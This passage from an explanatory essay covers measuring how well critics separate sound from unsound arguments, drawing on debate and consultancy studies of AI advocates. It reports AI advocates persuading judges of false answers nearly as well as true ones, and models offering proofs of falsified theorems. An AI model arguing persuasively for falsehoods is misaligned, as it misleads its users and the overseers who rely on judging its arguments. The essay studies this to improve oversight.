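If the critic passes 80% of arguments for a claim and 60% of arguments for its negation, it passes at least 60% of the arguments for whichever side is false. If each side submits the same number of arguments, either 57% or 43% of those that pass support the truth, and the test can't determine which. The 60% minimum applies only to arguments for the false side. Unsound arguments for the true side could pass less often, so the pass rate for all unsound arguments on the question could be below 60%.

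Repeating the test on several questions gives an upper bound on how well the critic separates true conclusions from false ones. Suppose the two pass rates are 0.8 and 0.6 on one question, 0.9 and 0.2 on another, and 0.5 and 0.5 on a third. The larger rates average 0.73 and the smaller ones 0.43. Arguments for true conclusions therefore pass at most 1.7 times as often as arguments for false ones, and they reach that ratio only if the larger rate always belongs to the true conclusion.

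A good result on this test is less informative than a bad one. If r = 0.9 and r′ = 0.1, the bound is only 0.1, but the actual rate is 0.9 if the false side is the one the critic passes more often. A critic that passes arguments for popular conclusions would produce this pattern. The test also doesn't measure how many sound arguments the critic rejects, so a critic that rejects everything gets a bound of zero.

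The two conclusions must conflict. The negation of "governments should never discount future welfare" is that they sometimes may, not that they always should. The bound also holds for any two claims that can't both be true, since at least one must be false. The bound fails if an ambiguous word lets both be true in different senses. Both sides need the same number of attempts, because undisclosed extra attempts on one side would inflate its pass rate.

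Language models will often argue for a conclusion whether or not it is true. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) cites a benchmark of theorems that researchers had altered to be false. The strongest model tested still offered a proof about 29% of the time.

### Judges who heard the wrong side

Researchers have run similar tests on factual questions, where an answer key shows which answer is false. In consultancy, a judge hears one advocate, who may have to defend a false answer. In debate, the judge hears advocates for both sides.

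In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after questioning a GPT-4o advocate whose side was assigned at random. Their counts for 448 consultancy sessions give the share of judges who agreed with the advocate's side.

| | Before hearing the advocate | After |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate had the true side | 62% | 84% |
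| Advocate had the false side | 39% | 63% |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The advocates persuaded judges about equally well on the true and false sides, so a judge's agreement was weaker evidence of truth after the conversation than before it. Debate, by contrast, raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, so the true side went from 1.7 to 2.3 times as likely as the false side to win the judge's agreement.

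Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found much the same using less familiar topics, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate. When advocates have the true side half the time, a judge who accepts true sides at rate t and false sides at rate f has an accuracy of 1/2 + (t − f)/2. Accuracy after consultancy was 48.75%, so people accepted true and false sides about equally often, and their agreement was almost no evidence that a side was true. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate. But the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group and finished only nine points higher, so the improvement may partly reflect a starting score that was low by chance.

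Language-model judges had mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that change could be due to chance.

Assigning advocates to false answers can make consultancy look worse than it would if they chose their own. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore let a model answer programming and logic problems and defend its own answer, with or without a critic who could agree or disagree. On three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding the critic lowered the judge's false pass rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejections roughly unchanged. It didn't help on the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge often summarized the objections without checking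 them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than later rebuttals.

The right design for estimating f depends on how the generator will be used. Assigned sides are the better match when someone picks a conclusion and asks the generator to argue for it, while the generator's own mistakes are the better match when it looks for an answer and then defends it.

Questions of opinion have no answer key, so experiments on them come closer to the test with opposite conclusions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used 145 scenarios and alternated which side the advocate defended. Advocates were more persuasive when they defended what the models already believed. A gap between r and r′ may therefore reflect the generator's opinions rather than the truth.

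### Valid arguments with false premises

Whether passing a valid argument with a false premise counts as a false pass depends on what the pass is supposed to certify.

Suppose that out of 100 arguments, 20 are sound, 30 are valid but have a false premise, and 50 are invalid. A critic that checks only validity passes 90% of valid arguments and 5% of invalid ones.

| What counts as correct | t | f | Likelihood ratio | Credibility |
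|---|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is valid | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.95 |
| The argument is valid and its premises are true | 0.90 | 0.37 | 2.4 | 0.38 |

If readers will treat a pass as a reason to believe the conclusion, a pass for a valid argument with a false premise should count as a false pass. Otherwise the critic will look far more reliable than it is for that purpose. If the critic's job is only to check the reasoning, such a pass is correct, but whoever publishes it should say that nobody has checked the premises.

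Readers can then judge the premises themselves. In this example, a reader who thinks the premises have a 60% chance of all being true, whether or not the argument is valid, should give a passing argument about a 57% chance of being sound. The conclusion is at least that likely to be true, since it could also be true for other reasons.

The test with opposite conclusions works only for critics that judge premises as well as reasoning. A critic that judges only validity can correctly pass nearly every argument on both sides, because each side can choose its own premises.
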